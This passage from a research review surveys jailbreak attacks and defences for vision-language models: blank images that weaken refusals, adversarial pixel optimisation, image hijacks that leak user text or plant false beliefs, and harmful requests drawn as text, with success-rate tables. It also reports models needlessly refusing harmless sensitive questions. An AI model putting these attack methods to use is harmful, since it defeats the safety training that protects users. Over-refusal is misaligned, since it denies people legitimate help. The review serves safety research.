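Li and colleagues conclude that training more of the language model's weights does more damage. The two versions of LLaVA-1.5 support this only weakly, since the blank image raised compliance by 28 points in one and 25 in the other. The gap between MiniGPT-v2 and MiniGPT-4 is wider, but those models differ in other ways. The blank image also raised MiniGPT-4's compliance by 6 points, which changed weights in the language model can't explain, because they stayed frozen during image training.

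### Safety training that left out images

LLaVA-1.5 probably learned to refuse only from text. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) presents VLGuard, which appeared after LLaVA-1.5, as the first safety training set for vision-language models. A request preceded by 576 visual tokens doesn't look much like a plain-text training example, so the habit of refusing may not carry over.

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) reports some evidence from inside Qwen3-VL-32B that refusals cover harmful images less well than harmful text. The researchers subtracted the model's average internal vector for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones, which gave a direction associated with refusal. They then measured how closely the vectors for new inputs pointed in that direction. The match was strongest for harmful text and only moderate for harmful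 images.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports that, before extra safety training, harmful requests to locate something in a picture lay closer to the model's harmless reference region than comparable harmful questions about a picture did. Safety training on one kind of task evidently doesn't carry over fully to another.

These results concern inputs whose meaning depends on a picture. With a blank image, the harmful request is still stated in the text, and the model can refuse the same text when no image is attached. A lack of training examples could explain why nobody corrected the problem, but adding the image must still change something inside the model that interferes with the refusal.

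### Measuring the shift inside the model

Wei and colleagues looked for that change in the vector that each layer computes for the last position of the input. For an image $I$ and text $T$, the effect of the image in one layer is

$$\Delta h = h(I,T)-h(\varnothing,T)$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the image has been removed. Most of this difference may have nothing to do with safety, since a useful model has to register what a picture shows. To isolate the relevant part, Wei and colleagues averaged the vectors of harmful inputs that the model answered ($\mu_{\text{jail}}$) and of harmful inputs that it refused ($\mu_{\text{ref}}$). The jailbreak direction runs from the second average to the first:

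$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{jail}}-\mu_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{jail}}-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

The jailbreak-related shift is the dot product $s=\Delta h\cdot d$, which measures how far the image moves the model in the direction $d$. Dividing $s$ by the length of $\Delta h$ gives a normalised value that can be compared across layers. This value was typically above 0.3 for harmful inputs that the model answered and below 0.1 for harmless ones.

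Successful jailbreaks lie further along the jailbreak direction partly because Wei and colleagues defined it by comparing them with refusals. Their intervention experiments are stronger evidence. For harmful inputs that LLaVA-1.5 had refused, they pushed the model's internal vectors along this direction without changing the image or text. The model then complied with 67.7% to 80.1% of these inputs, depending on the size of the push. A push of the same size in a random direction produced compliance in at most 1.6%.

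The direction also seems fairly general. Directions calculated from three different sets of harmful requests were similar, and each worked almost as well on the other sets as on its own. So the vector at the end of the input does affect whether LLaVA-1.5 refuses. But these experiments used images related to the requests, not blank ones, so applying the results to the white square is an inference. Wei and colleagues found that the shift got smaller as they covered a related picture with random noise, which suggests that a blank image causes a weaker version of the same effect.

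### Does the model still recognise the harm?

Wei and colleagues argue that a model given an image with a harmful request recognises the harm but fails to refuse. Simple classifiers could separate three groups almost perfectly using the vectors from LLaVA-1.5's middle and later layers: harmless inputs, harmful inputs that it refused, and harmful inputs that it answered. Earlier researchers had proposed instead that images prevent a model from telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

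This test is rather easy because the harmless inputs came from a data set used to train LLaVA, while the harmful ones came from HADES and a second safety test. A classifier could separate the two groups by topic or style, even if the model had no useful representation of harm. Harmless questions about crime or self-harm would have been a better comparison.

Wei and colleagues also searched LLaVA-1.5's harmful replies for warnings. On HADES, 76.18% of the successful jailbreaks contained one, which suggests that the model had detected a problem. However, the search counted phrases as general as "please note that". Zhang and colleagues noticed that, with a blank image, replies instead tended to leave warnings out. In their example, LLaVA-1.5 opened its text-only reply to a phishing request by calling it illegal and unethical, and then answered anyway. With the white square attached, it began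 with the instructions.

The two findings are compatible, since a reply can leave out a warning at the start and still include one at the end. But they don't show whether a blank image only blocks refusal or also weakens the model's representation of harm. Wei and colleagues have better evidence that the internal shift affects refusal than that the model fully recognises what it is doing.

### Subtracting part of the shift

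JRS-Rem, the defence that Wei and colleagues built on this analysis, removes the image's contribution along the jailbreak direction. If the normalised shift in a layer exceeds 0.2, the software changes the last vector to

$$\hat h=h(I,T)-s\,d$$

before the model produces the first token of its reply. It makes no change if the shift is below 0.2.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers instead of thousands. With text alone the vector is (2, 1), and with the image it is (5, 5), so the image has moved it by (3, 4), a distance of 5. If the jailbreak direction is (1, 0), then $s$ is 3 and the normalised shift is 0.6. JRS-Rem subtracts 3 from the first number, which leaves (2, 5). This returns the first number to its text-only value without undoing the image's effect on the second.

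Wei and colleagues estimated the direction for each model from 50 successful jailbreaks and 50 refusals, and left both sets out of the tests. The compliance rates below are for HADES requests that came with a related picture and a written keyword. MM-Vet tests general visual conversation, and ScienceQA consists of school science questions.

| Model | Compliance, before → after | MM-Vet, before → after | ScienceQA, before → after |
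|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% → 12.4% | 32.1 → 31.6 | 64.0 → 64.0 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7% → 2.1% | 35.0 → 35.0 | 62.7 → 62.7 |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7% → 6.1% | 39.5 → 38.3 | 81.4 → 81.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.9% → 2.8% | 55.2 → 54.7 | 80.4 → 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1% → 2.0% | 57.6 → 56.4 | 83.8 → 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4% → 0.9% | 54.5 → 54.1 | 86.8 → 85.3 |

Subtracting an equally large component in a random direction left LLaVA-1.5 complying with 84.2% of the requests, so disturbing the vectors isn't enough to restore refusals. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier, less selective method called CMRM. The version that Wei and colleagues tested measures the shift caused by a blank image and subtracts all of it. With CMRM, LLaVA-1.5 still complied with 74.5% of the requests, and its score on MME,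 a test of yes-or-no questions about pictures, fell from 1,754.9 to 679.8, whereas JRS-Rem left the MME score unchanged.

JRS-Rem may do more than undo the effect of the image. LLaVA-1.5's 12.4% with the defence is less than half the 26.13% that Li and colleagues measured without an image, although the two teams used different judges. If the defence also makes the model more cautious in general, it could cause needless refusals. Tests using school science and general visual questions would reveal few of these, because few of those questions come close to being harmful.

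The 0.2 threshold preserves some of the model's usefulness. When Wei and colleagues lowered it to zero, compliance on HADES fell by only one more point, but LLaVA-1.5's ScienceQA score dropped from 64.0 to 59.3. The defence also processes the input two more times before the reply begins. Wei and colleagues call the added time negligible for long replies, but a user who sends many images and wants a one-word answer would notice it more.

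An attacker who knew about JRS-Rem and computed pixel changes to evade it succeeded on only 14% of 100 requests, though another method of attack might do better. Wei and colleagues haven't tested JRS-Rem on models with more than 19 billion parameters. It also requires access to the model's internal vectors, so a company could add it to its own product, but a customer using an API could not.

### Teaching refusals with images

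Safety training that includes images addresses the gap more directly. VLGuard's training set has about 2,000 images, prepared with help from GPT-4V. Developers can mix the examples into the original image training or train on them afterwards. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* reports that this made models much safer and kept them helpful, but warns that more sophisticated attacks may still succeed.

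The training seems more likely to extend the language model's existing habit of refusal to images than to reteach the model what is harmful, because 2,000 images would probably be too few for that.

Safety training can make a model less helpful, but the effect depends on the model. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares models trained with 3,000 VLGuard safety instructions and 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA-1.5's training data. LLaVA-1.5-7B stayed as helpful as before. InternVL2-8B complied with fewer harmful requests but became overdefensive and noticeably less helpful. The paper attributes LLaVA-1.5's result to the ordinary examples, which matched its original training data. Developers who add safety examples to another model may therefore need ordinary examples that suit it.

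The same paper introduces a data set, Robust-VLGuard. The researchers used it to train only the vision encoder, adding random noise to most of the images. Training took about three hours on one A100 processor. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) instead freezes the encoder and trains the language model on threat-related images. This is meant to make the model more cautious in character, whereas VLGuard uses examples labelled safe or unsafe.

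*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* measures the effect of such training inside a model by placing requests on a scale where higher values are closer to the region associated with refusal. After training, harmful requests to locate something rose from 0.23 to 0.56 in Qwen3-VL, and harmless ones rose from 0.15 to 0.25. In VisionReasoner, the harmful requests rose from 0.08 to 0.49 and the harmless ones from 0.04 to 0.11. The training separated the two groups more clearly, but it also moved harmless requests a little towards refusal.

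### When a blank image makes a model refuse more

In 2024, commercial models already differed in how a blank image affected their refusals. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4V complied with 4.80% of the HADES requests on text alone and 3.87% with a blank image, so the image did not weaken its refusals. Google's Gemini Pro Vision complied with none of the requests on text alone but 23.33% with a blank image. A score of exactly zero in all five categories is a little suspicious, but even the text model Gemini Pro complied with only 7.50%, well below 23.33%.

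Zhang and colleagues found that the effect has reversed in several newer models. They gave each model 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless questions about sensitive subjects, with and without a blank white image. They kept the text identical in both conditions and used the same image every time.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, without → with image | Harmless but sensitive questions refused, without → with image |
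|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% → 0% | 12% → 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% → 1% | 12% → 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 5% | 11% → 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% → 13% | 16% → 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2% → 1% | 54% → 82% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% → 7% | 37% → 38% |
| Pixtral-12B | 48% → 81% | 4% → 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37% → 76% | 10% → 2% |

Adding an image still weakens refusals in Pixtral and LLaVA-1.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every harmful request when the image was attached, but also refused more than half of the harmless questions. This caution mostly didn't extend to neutral instructions. On 100 of these, refusals rose by at most two percentage points in three of the four commercial models, but from 1% to 14% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

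The sensitive questions in the table cover only deception and harassment, because Zhang and colleagues took them from the start of a file sorted by topic. When they repeated the test with 300 questions from ten categories, the increases were slightly larger, at 52 points for Claude, 36 for GPT-4o-mini and 35 for Flash-Lite. Claude's refusals of harmless questions about deception rose from 6.7% to 86.7%.

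The increase in refusals depends on which uninformative image is attached. Flash-Lite refused 22 points more often with a black square than with a white one of the same size, and Qwen3-VL-8B refused 16 points more often with a blank square 1,536 pixels wide than with one 256 pixels wide. A company could defend the increase as a reasonable precaution if users attach images to dangerous requests more often than to harmless ones, but that wouldn't justify these differences between uninformative images. Telling Claude that the image was a meaningless placeholder and should be ignored reduced the increase only from 54 points to 42.

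Input length doesn't explain the effect in Qwen3-VL-8B. The largest blank image, which took 2,304 visual tokens, raised the model's refusals of harmless questions from 54% to 86%. When Zhang and colleagues instead added about as many tokens of irrelevant text, the rate stayed at 54%. The effect also doesn't require a filter outside the model, since they ran Qwen3-VL-8B on their own servers without one. Filters may still contribute to the results of the commercial services.

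Image safety training could have caused the reversal, much as VLGuard made InternVL2-8B too cautious. In the Qwen family, only Qwen3-VL had a large increase in needless refusals. But each release also changed the vision encoder and other training data, so Zhang and colleagues can't identify the cause.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if 1% of requests to Claude are harmful, one harmful answer would have to be 280 times as bad as one needless refusal for the blank image to pay for itself:

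$$\frac{0.99}{0.01}\times\frac{51}{18}\approx 280$$

Here 51 is the rise in needless refusals and 18 is the rise in prevented harmful answers, both in percentage points. The formula treats every harmless request as a sensitive one. Most real requests are probably closer to the neutral instructions, on which Claude's refusals didn't rise, so 280 is likely too high. The needless refusals still affect people with a legitimate reason to ask about a sensitive subject.

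### What the published safety scores measure

Developers' scores for image input usually don't measure whether adding a picture weakens refusals. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a second-hand collection of results, gives the reasoning version of GPT-5, released in 2025, a safety score of 96.8 for hateful content and between 98 and 100 in five other categories. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scores between 94.6 and 99.5. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer needless refusals, but that claim isn't specific to images.

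Independent results vary more. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) finds that models with strong scores on standard tests did much worse when researchers tried to get around their safety training. According to the project page, XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, GPT-5.2 gave safe replies in 97.24% of the adversarial image tests. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL fell to about 60% on one of the test sets.

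None of these figures isolates the effect of attaching an image, because that requires also testing the same request without one. They also don't cover Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. Even a test that compares requests with and without an image can mislead if it includes only harmful requests. On the harmful half of Zhang and colleagues' test, adding a blank image made Claude Sonnet 4.6 look perfectly safe.

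## Images altered pixel by pixel to break safety training

Even a blank image can weaken a model's refusals, but an attacker who has the model's weights can go further and calculate which pixel changes make a harmful reply most likely. Researchers call the result an adversarial image. It can look like an ordinary photograph or like coloured noise, depending on how far the attacker lets the pixels change.

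### One image against 40 requests

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, built such images from 66 abusive sentences about a gender, a race and humanity as a whole. They searched for the image $x$ that made a model most likely to write those sentences:

$$\min_{x}\ \sum_{i=1}^{66}-\log p(y_i\mid x)\qquad\text{with}\qquad |x_j-x_j^{0}|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } j$$

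Each $y_i$ is one of the sentences, $x^0$ is the original picture (a panda), and $j$ runs over the colour values of all its pixels. Training a language model minimises the same kind of sum by adjusting the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. No colour value can change by more than $\varepsilon$. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the tightest limit was 16, so a value of 120 could end up anywhere between 104 and 136.

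The calculation contains no harmful request. Qi and colleagues added requests only afterwards, next to the finished image. They wrote 40 of them, sampled ten replies to each, and judged the replies by hand. Their main target was MiniGPT-4, which joins a vision encoder to a frozen Vicuna with 13 billion parameters. These are the shares of replies that complied:

| Input added to the request | Attacks on social groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
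|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered panda | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Panda, changes up to 16 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Panda, changes up to 32 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Panda, changes up to 64 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Image with no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text, no image | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The percentages imply that the four columns cover 13, 9, 15 and 3 requests, so the ups and downs in the last one mean little. Across all 40, compliance rose from about 40% with the unaltered panda to 67% at the tightest limit and 82% with no limit. The unaltered panda is a good baseline because it includes any effect of attaching an image. MiniGPT-4 complied with half the requests about violence and crime even with this unaltered image, so it was an easy target.

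The model complied with more requests about disinformation and crime, even though none of the 66 sentences was included to teach either. Qi and colleagues compare the attack to prompt tuning, which adapts a frozen language model to a new task by optimising part of its input. The image seems to work like a few examples of the kind of text the model should produce, and the model generalises from them.

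They also attacked InstructBLIP and a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat, which had more thorough safety training than Vicuna. They gave each model 1,225 text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. The attack raised the LLaVA model's share of toxic continuations from 9.2% to 52.3%. But insults are easier to produce than useful instructions for a crime, so this test is weaker evidence about jailbreaks than the 40 requests.

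### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

To improve the image, the attacker needs to know how the sum, here called $L$, would respond to a small change in each colour value. This response is the gradient. In a model like LLaVA it is a product of three parts:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}$$

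where $z$ stands for the vision encoder's vectors and $h$ for the visual tokens. The language model, the connector and the encoder all consist of multiplications, additions and functions without jumps, so software can calculate each part. Developers use $\partial L/\partial h$ when they train the connector. The attacker carries the same calculation back to the pixels, moves every colour value slightly in the direction that lowers $L$, and repeats.

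If each value moves by a small $\varepsilon$ in its best direction, $L$ falls by roughly

$$\varepsilon\sum_j\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so changes that are hard to see can add up to a large effect.

An attacker can't adjust a word slightly, because each token's vector comes from a fixed list and a small step along the gradient almost always lands between entries. The attacker has to swap whole tokens instead and check whether $L$ has fallen. Qi and colleagues ran such a search over 32 tokens, the number of vectors an image takes up in MiniGPT-4. The search needed about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and still ended with a higher $L$.

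*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks meant to make models write particular toxic phrases, and found an even wider gap between text and images. The best text attack succeeded against Vicuna 8% of the time, while image attacks succeeded every time against three open models, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the other two, but by its own measurements, the image changes needed to attack LLaVA were between a fifth and a third as large as for the others. In one of the text attacks, Vicuna wrote an obscenity and then added that it was kidding, but the test checked only whether the phrase appeared.

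The text attacks may have done poorly because Vicuna resisted them or because the attacks themselves were weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues tested text attacks on GPT-2, an older language model, using puzzles where they knew some input would produce the required output. The better attack solved only 11% of the puzzles, and 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. A failed text attack was therefore weak evidence that a model was safe, and the researchers conjectured that stronger text attacks would succeed.

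*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) soon proved them right. It tested a newer text method called GCG on a LLaVA model built on Llama 2 Chat. GCG made the model comply with 82% of harmful requests, compared with 76% to 92% for altered images, where the limit on changes to colour values ranged from 4 to 32. Images still gave the attacker finer control. When the goal was to make the model write one exact sentence, GCG succeeded 13.5% of the time and the images 94% to 100%.

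### Forcing other behaviour

Bailey and colleagues used image attacks to make the model write a fixed sentence advertising a malicious website, copy the user's text into a command that would email it to the attacker, comply with harmful requests, or answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

| Largest change per colour value | Fixed sentence | Leaked text | Harmful request | Tower in Rome |
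|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original image) | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |

Changing pixel values by 4 out of 255 is barely visible, and it was enough for three of the four. Compliance with harmful requests dropped to 64% when the size of the change was not limited, probably because the image was fitted too closely to its target, an agreeable opening phrase. The model sometimes wrote the phrase without going on to answer the request.

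The Eiffel Tower attack needed a different target because a false belief affects many possible answers. Bailey and colleagues put an instruction about Rome before each of a large set of ordinary prompts and recorded the probabilities the model gave to each next token. They then optimised the image to reproduce those probabilities without the instruction. When they asked which river runs beside the tower, the model named the Tiber, which the instruction had not mentioned.

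An attacker may control only part of what the model receives, such as an advertisement in a screenshot. When the attacker controlled a square of 60 by 60 pixels in the same place each time, about 7% of the image, the model still produced the fixed sentence 95% of the time, but the leak worked only 4% of the time. If the square could be anywhere, it had to cover about half the image before the model reliably produced the sentence.

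*JaiLIP* (2025) replaces the fixed limit on each colour value with a penalty on the average squared difference from the original picture. The attack can then make larger changes where they help most and smaller ones elsewhere. On BLIP-2, its images looked about as close to the original as images made with a fixed limit of 16, and they drew more toxic replies than fixed-limit images did at any limit tested. In a press release, Florida International University (2026), where the method was developed, says it nearly doubled harmful replies overall and warns small businesses about their AI agents. The tests used BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, research models from 2023, so they provide little evidence about the products a business would buy today.

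### Images that work on one model only

All these attacks require the target's weights. They would also threaten closed models if an image computed on an open model worked on other models, but early evidence on this was mixed. In Qi and colleagues' toxicity test, an image made for MiniGPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's share of toxic continuations from 34.2% to 57.5%. For the Llama 2 version of LLaVA, the best image made on another model raised the share from 9.2% to 20.6%, far below the 52.3% for an image made on LLaVA itself. These are the strongest results from four images per pair of models. Bailey and colleagues found no transfer. An image they optimised on both LLaVA and InstructBLIP forced the fixed sentence in 99.8% and 80.6% of cases respectively, but in none on BLIP-2.

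Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found that images optimised to jailbreak one model did not reliably jailbreak others with the methods of the time. They used more than 40 open models, including 18 they built themselves, with various vision encoders, language models and training data. They optimised images on one model at a time, tried them on the others, and had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and how useful the replies were.

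Every image worked on the model it was optimised against, but almost none worked on any other, even when the models shared an encoder or a language model. Each image optimised against a group of eight models broke all eight, in about as many steps as it took to break one, but still failed on every model outside the group.

Attack images partly worked on other models only when those models were nearly identical to the one attacked. Four models started from the same encoder, language model and random connector weights, and trained on overlapping data. An image made for one of them raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model attacked. Images also transferred to later versions of the same model, but they worked less well the longer training had continued. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not much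 above the 30% without an attack.

Schaeffer and colleagues got strong transfer only when they attacked eight near-copies of the target at once. Even then, the attack failed on one near-copy whose training had a separate first stage for the connector alone, as LLaVA-1.5's does. Its encoder and language model had started out identical to those of the attacked models, so how the connector passes visual information to the language model seems to matter a great deal.

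Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that adversarial images fail to transfer to other models for the same reason they are easy to optimise, which is that an image can take so many forms. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 can form about $10^{104}$ combinations, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels can take about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ forms. With so many to choose from, the search can easily find an image that exploits peculiarities of the models it was optimised against, whether there is one or eight. They suggest that tighter constraints on the image might produce better transfer.

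### The claims of 2026

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) followed that suggestion in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. While optimising their image on Qwen2-VL-7B, they kept moving, rotating and resizing it, so that only patterns that survive such changes were useful. They also penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and rewarded replies with the right meaning, whatever their wording. The finished image contains shapes that resemble letters, which other models have presumably also learned to recognise.

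On five other open models, average compliance with AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, rose from 6% without an attack to 52% with this single image. Part of the increase comes from the wording that Cui and colleagues put around each request. On LLaVA-1.6, the wording alone raised compliance from 21% to 91%, and adding the image raised it only to 93%. The image mattered much more on two Qwen models, where compliance was 10% and 0.4% with the wording alone and rose to 72% and 36% when the image was added.

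The commercial models in this study were small and cheap ones, and Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests:

| Model | No attack | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |

The percentages appear to come from about 50 requests per model, so the increase for Claude amounts to about five replies.

In October 2026, Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported results on stronger models in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, with average success rates of 41.94% on GPT-5.6 and 47.05% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They computed the images on Qwen3-VL-8B, but also trained small classifiers on the target model's replies to earlier jailbreak images. The classifiers predict which images the target will answer and which will produce harmful content. This attack is realistic, since anyone can send images to a commercial model and record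 the replies, but it requires more than copying an image from one model to another.

These rates may overstate the danger. The 13 categories of requests include financial advice, legal opinions and political lobbying, which many companies would allow a model to discuss. Cui and colleagues dropped financial, legal and health advice from one of their tests because some models treat it as harmful and others don't. On GPT-5.6, financial advice and legal opinions had two of the three highest success rates Zhang and colleagues single out, at 59.83% and 56.11%. For the two commercial models, they compare their images with FigStep, an attack that writes the request into a picture and succeeded 17.25% and 19.71% of the time. Their images succeeded more often, but the comparison doesn't show how much the altered pixels raise the success rate over making the request alone.

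Transfer between open models now looks well supported. Zhang and colleagues' images succeeded on 70% of requests to InternVL3.5 and 79% of requests to Gemma 3. FORCE, a rival method they ran on the same models, reached 66% and 75%. Schaeffer and colleagues' negative result therefore no longer holds for the best attacks, although it still holds for simple ones. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon.

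### What this means for open and closed models

Developers of an open-weight model should assume that an attacker can find an image that breaks the model's safety training. Schaeffer and colleagues found such an image for every model they attacked, and models with safety training took about as long to break as those without. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers gain little from these images, because they could also retrain the model to stop refusing.

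Companies that build services on open models face a greater risk. An attacker can compute an image on a private copy of the model, then upload it to the service or plant it where the service's users will encounter it. Training the model further gives uncertain protection. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests with later versions of one model, the image was still partly effective after a little extra training and became nearly useless only after much longer training.

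Attackers who target a closed model have to rely on transfer from other models or learn from its replies. Repeated attempts cost money and give the company a chance to notice the attacker's account. The 2026 results suggest that keeping the weights secret still makes these attacks harder but no longer rules them out. Secrecy also gives little protection against attacks that need no gradients, such as harmful requests written into a picture.

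### Cleaning the image

A company can try to destroy the computed pattern before the image reaches the model. Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then has an image generator remove the noise. Ideally the generator restores the panda without the attacker's changes. They measured the share of toxic continuations from MiniGPT-4, which was 34.8% with the unaltered panda:

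| Attacker's limit | No cleaning | Light noise | Medium noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| None | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

Light and heavy noise removed less than a third of the increase caused by the faintest alteration, so Qi and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that all three noise levels work. The smallest changes were unexpectedly the hardest to remove, but this may be chance, because the study apparently used only one image for each limit on the size of the alteration. Cleaning could also cause problems for ordinary users, because a generator that redraws fine detail could change the small print in a scanned contract.

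These images were not made to survive cleaning. An attacker who knows about the cleaning step can include it in the optimisation, or look for an image that still works after many random changes. Qi and colleagues warn that DiffPure might fail against such an attacker, but they did not test this. Bailey and colleagues tried random noise and JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, on their own images. The squares that worked anywhere in the picture withstood a lot of both, though nobody had optimised them for that. Zhang and colleagues report that their images also stay effective after resizing, compression, cropping and blurring, so these common steps are not a reliable defence.

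### Training a sturdier encoder

Another approach is to change the vision encoder so that small pixel changes hardly affect its output. In general form, robust training looks for encoder weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon}\ d\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the encoder, $\delta$ is the change to the image and $d$ measures the difference between the resulting vectors. The training program repeatedly finds the most damaging change within the limit, then adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. A further condition has to keep the vectors informative, or the encoder could satisfy the formula by giving every image the same output. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applies a robust encoder to Qi and colleagues' attack, to another attack that optimises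 pixels, and to HADES, which uses generated pictures. The defence is aimed mainly at the attacks that optimise pixels.

Progress on the same problem in image classification has been slow. Bailey and colleagues cite a public ranking of defended classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. With colour changes of up to 8, the best classifier correctly classified 65.88% of the pictures in October 2020 and 70.69% in August 2023. They add that several earlier defences seemed to work only because they made gradients hard to compute, and failed once attackers adapted.

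Assuming a limit $\varepsilon$ on changes to the image is a particular weakness against jailbreaks. The limit makes sense when an attacker has to hide the changes from a person, as with an image planted on a web page. But a user who wants to jailbreak a model doesn't need to hide them, and can upload an image that looks like pure noise, far outside any range the encoder was trained on.

JRS-Rem, which subtracts the image's push towards compliance inside the model, mostly worked even against an attacker who knew about it. A company can also run a separate filter on the model's replies, which doesn't depend on recognising the altered image. Qi and colleagues note that such filters make mistakes and disagree with one another, and that an attacker running an open model on their own computer can leave them out.

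## Harmful requests conveyed in pictures instead of words

Writing a harmful request on a picture requires neither skill nor access to a model's weights, unlike making an adversarial image. A user can upload the picture with an innocent-looking typed message, and in 2023 this made several open models comply with most requests. Some newer models refuse such pictures almost every time, so researchers have turned to pictures that imply a request without stating it.

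### Drawn text in 2023

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) turned harmful requests into pictures of text. GPT-4 wrote the 500 requests, 50 on each of ten topics that OpenAI and Meta restrict, and the researchers checked them by hand. They sent each picture with a harmless typed message asking the model to respond to it, so the harmful meaning reached the model only through the visual tokens. Six open models, including two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, complied with 82.50% of the requests on average. Gong and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to understand visual tokens but not to refuse harmful requests conveyed through them.

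*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared drawn text with other pictures. It took 1,680 questions in 13 categories and moved the key phrase from each into an image. Each question had three versions of the image: a generated picture of the phrase, the phrase drawn as text, and both together, giving 5,040 question-image pairs. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5-7B complied. The last two columns split the published average into eight clearly harmful categories, such as fraud and malware, and five that cover politics or legal, financial and health advice.

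| Input | All 13 categories | Eight harmful categories | Five advice and politics categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question, no image | 41.0% | 11.4% | 88.4% |
| Generated picture | 45.4% | 16.1% | 92.2% |
| Drawn text | 71.5% | 55.2% | 97.6% |
| Both | 72.1% | 55.6% | 98.6% |

The published average makes typed requests look more dangerous than they were and drawn text look less effective, because LLaVA-1.5 already gave most of the advice when users typed the question. In the harmful categories, drawing the key phrase as text in the image raised compliance almost fivefold, while a generated picture of what the phrase described added less than five percentage points. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a newer test of 17 models, labels each case by the severity of the harm and by how well the text and the image each conceal it, which should make such averages easier to interpret.

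An unrelated photograph did not have this effect. With one attached, LLaVA-1.5 complied with about 5.1% of requests about illegal activity and 2.3% of those about hate speech, roughly the same as without an image. This appears to conflict with the finding that the blank white image doubled the same model's compliance. However, the two experiments used different requests and judges, and a street scene may affect the model differently from a white square.

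The two teams also disagree about a simple defence, changing the model's prompt. Liu and colleagues found that a written instruction to refuse harmful requests reduced compliance considerably. Gong and colleagues found that changing the system prompt did not stop FigStep, and neither did adding random noise or using software to detect drawn text.

### What newer models do with drawn text

In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tried FigStep on five newer models with 313 harmful requests. They also tried MML, an attack that disguises the drawn text so the model has to decode it. Each request got one attempt. The last column gives the MML results for two kinds of disguise.

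| Model | Plain drawn text | Disguised drawn text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 81% and 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 2% and 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 90% and 41% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29% | 96% and 95% |
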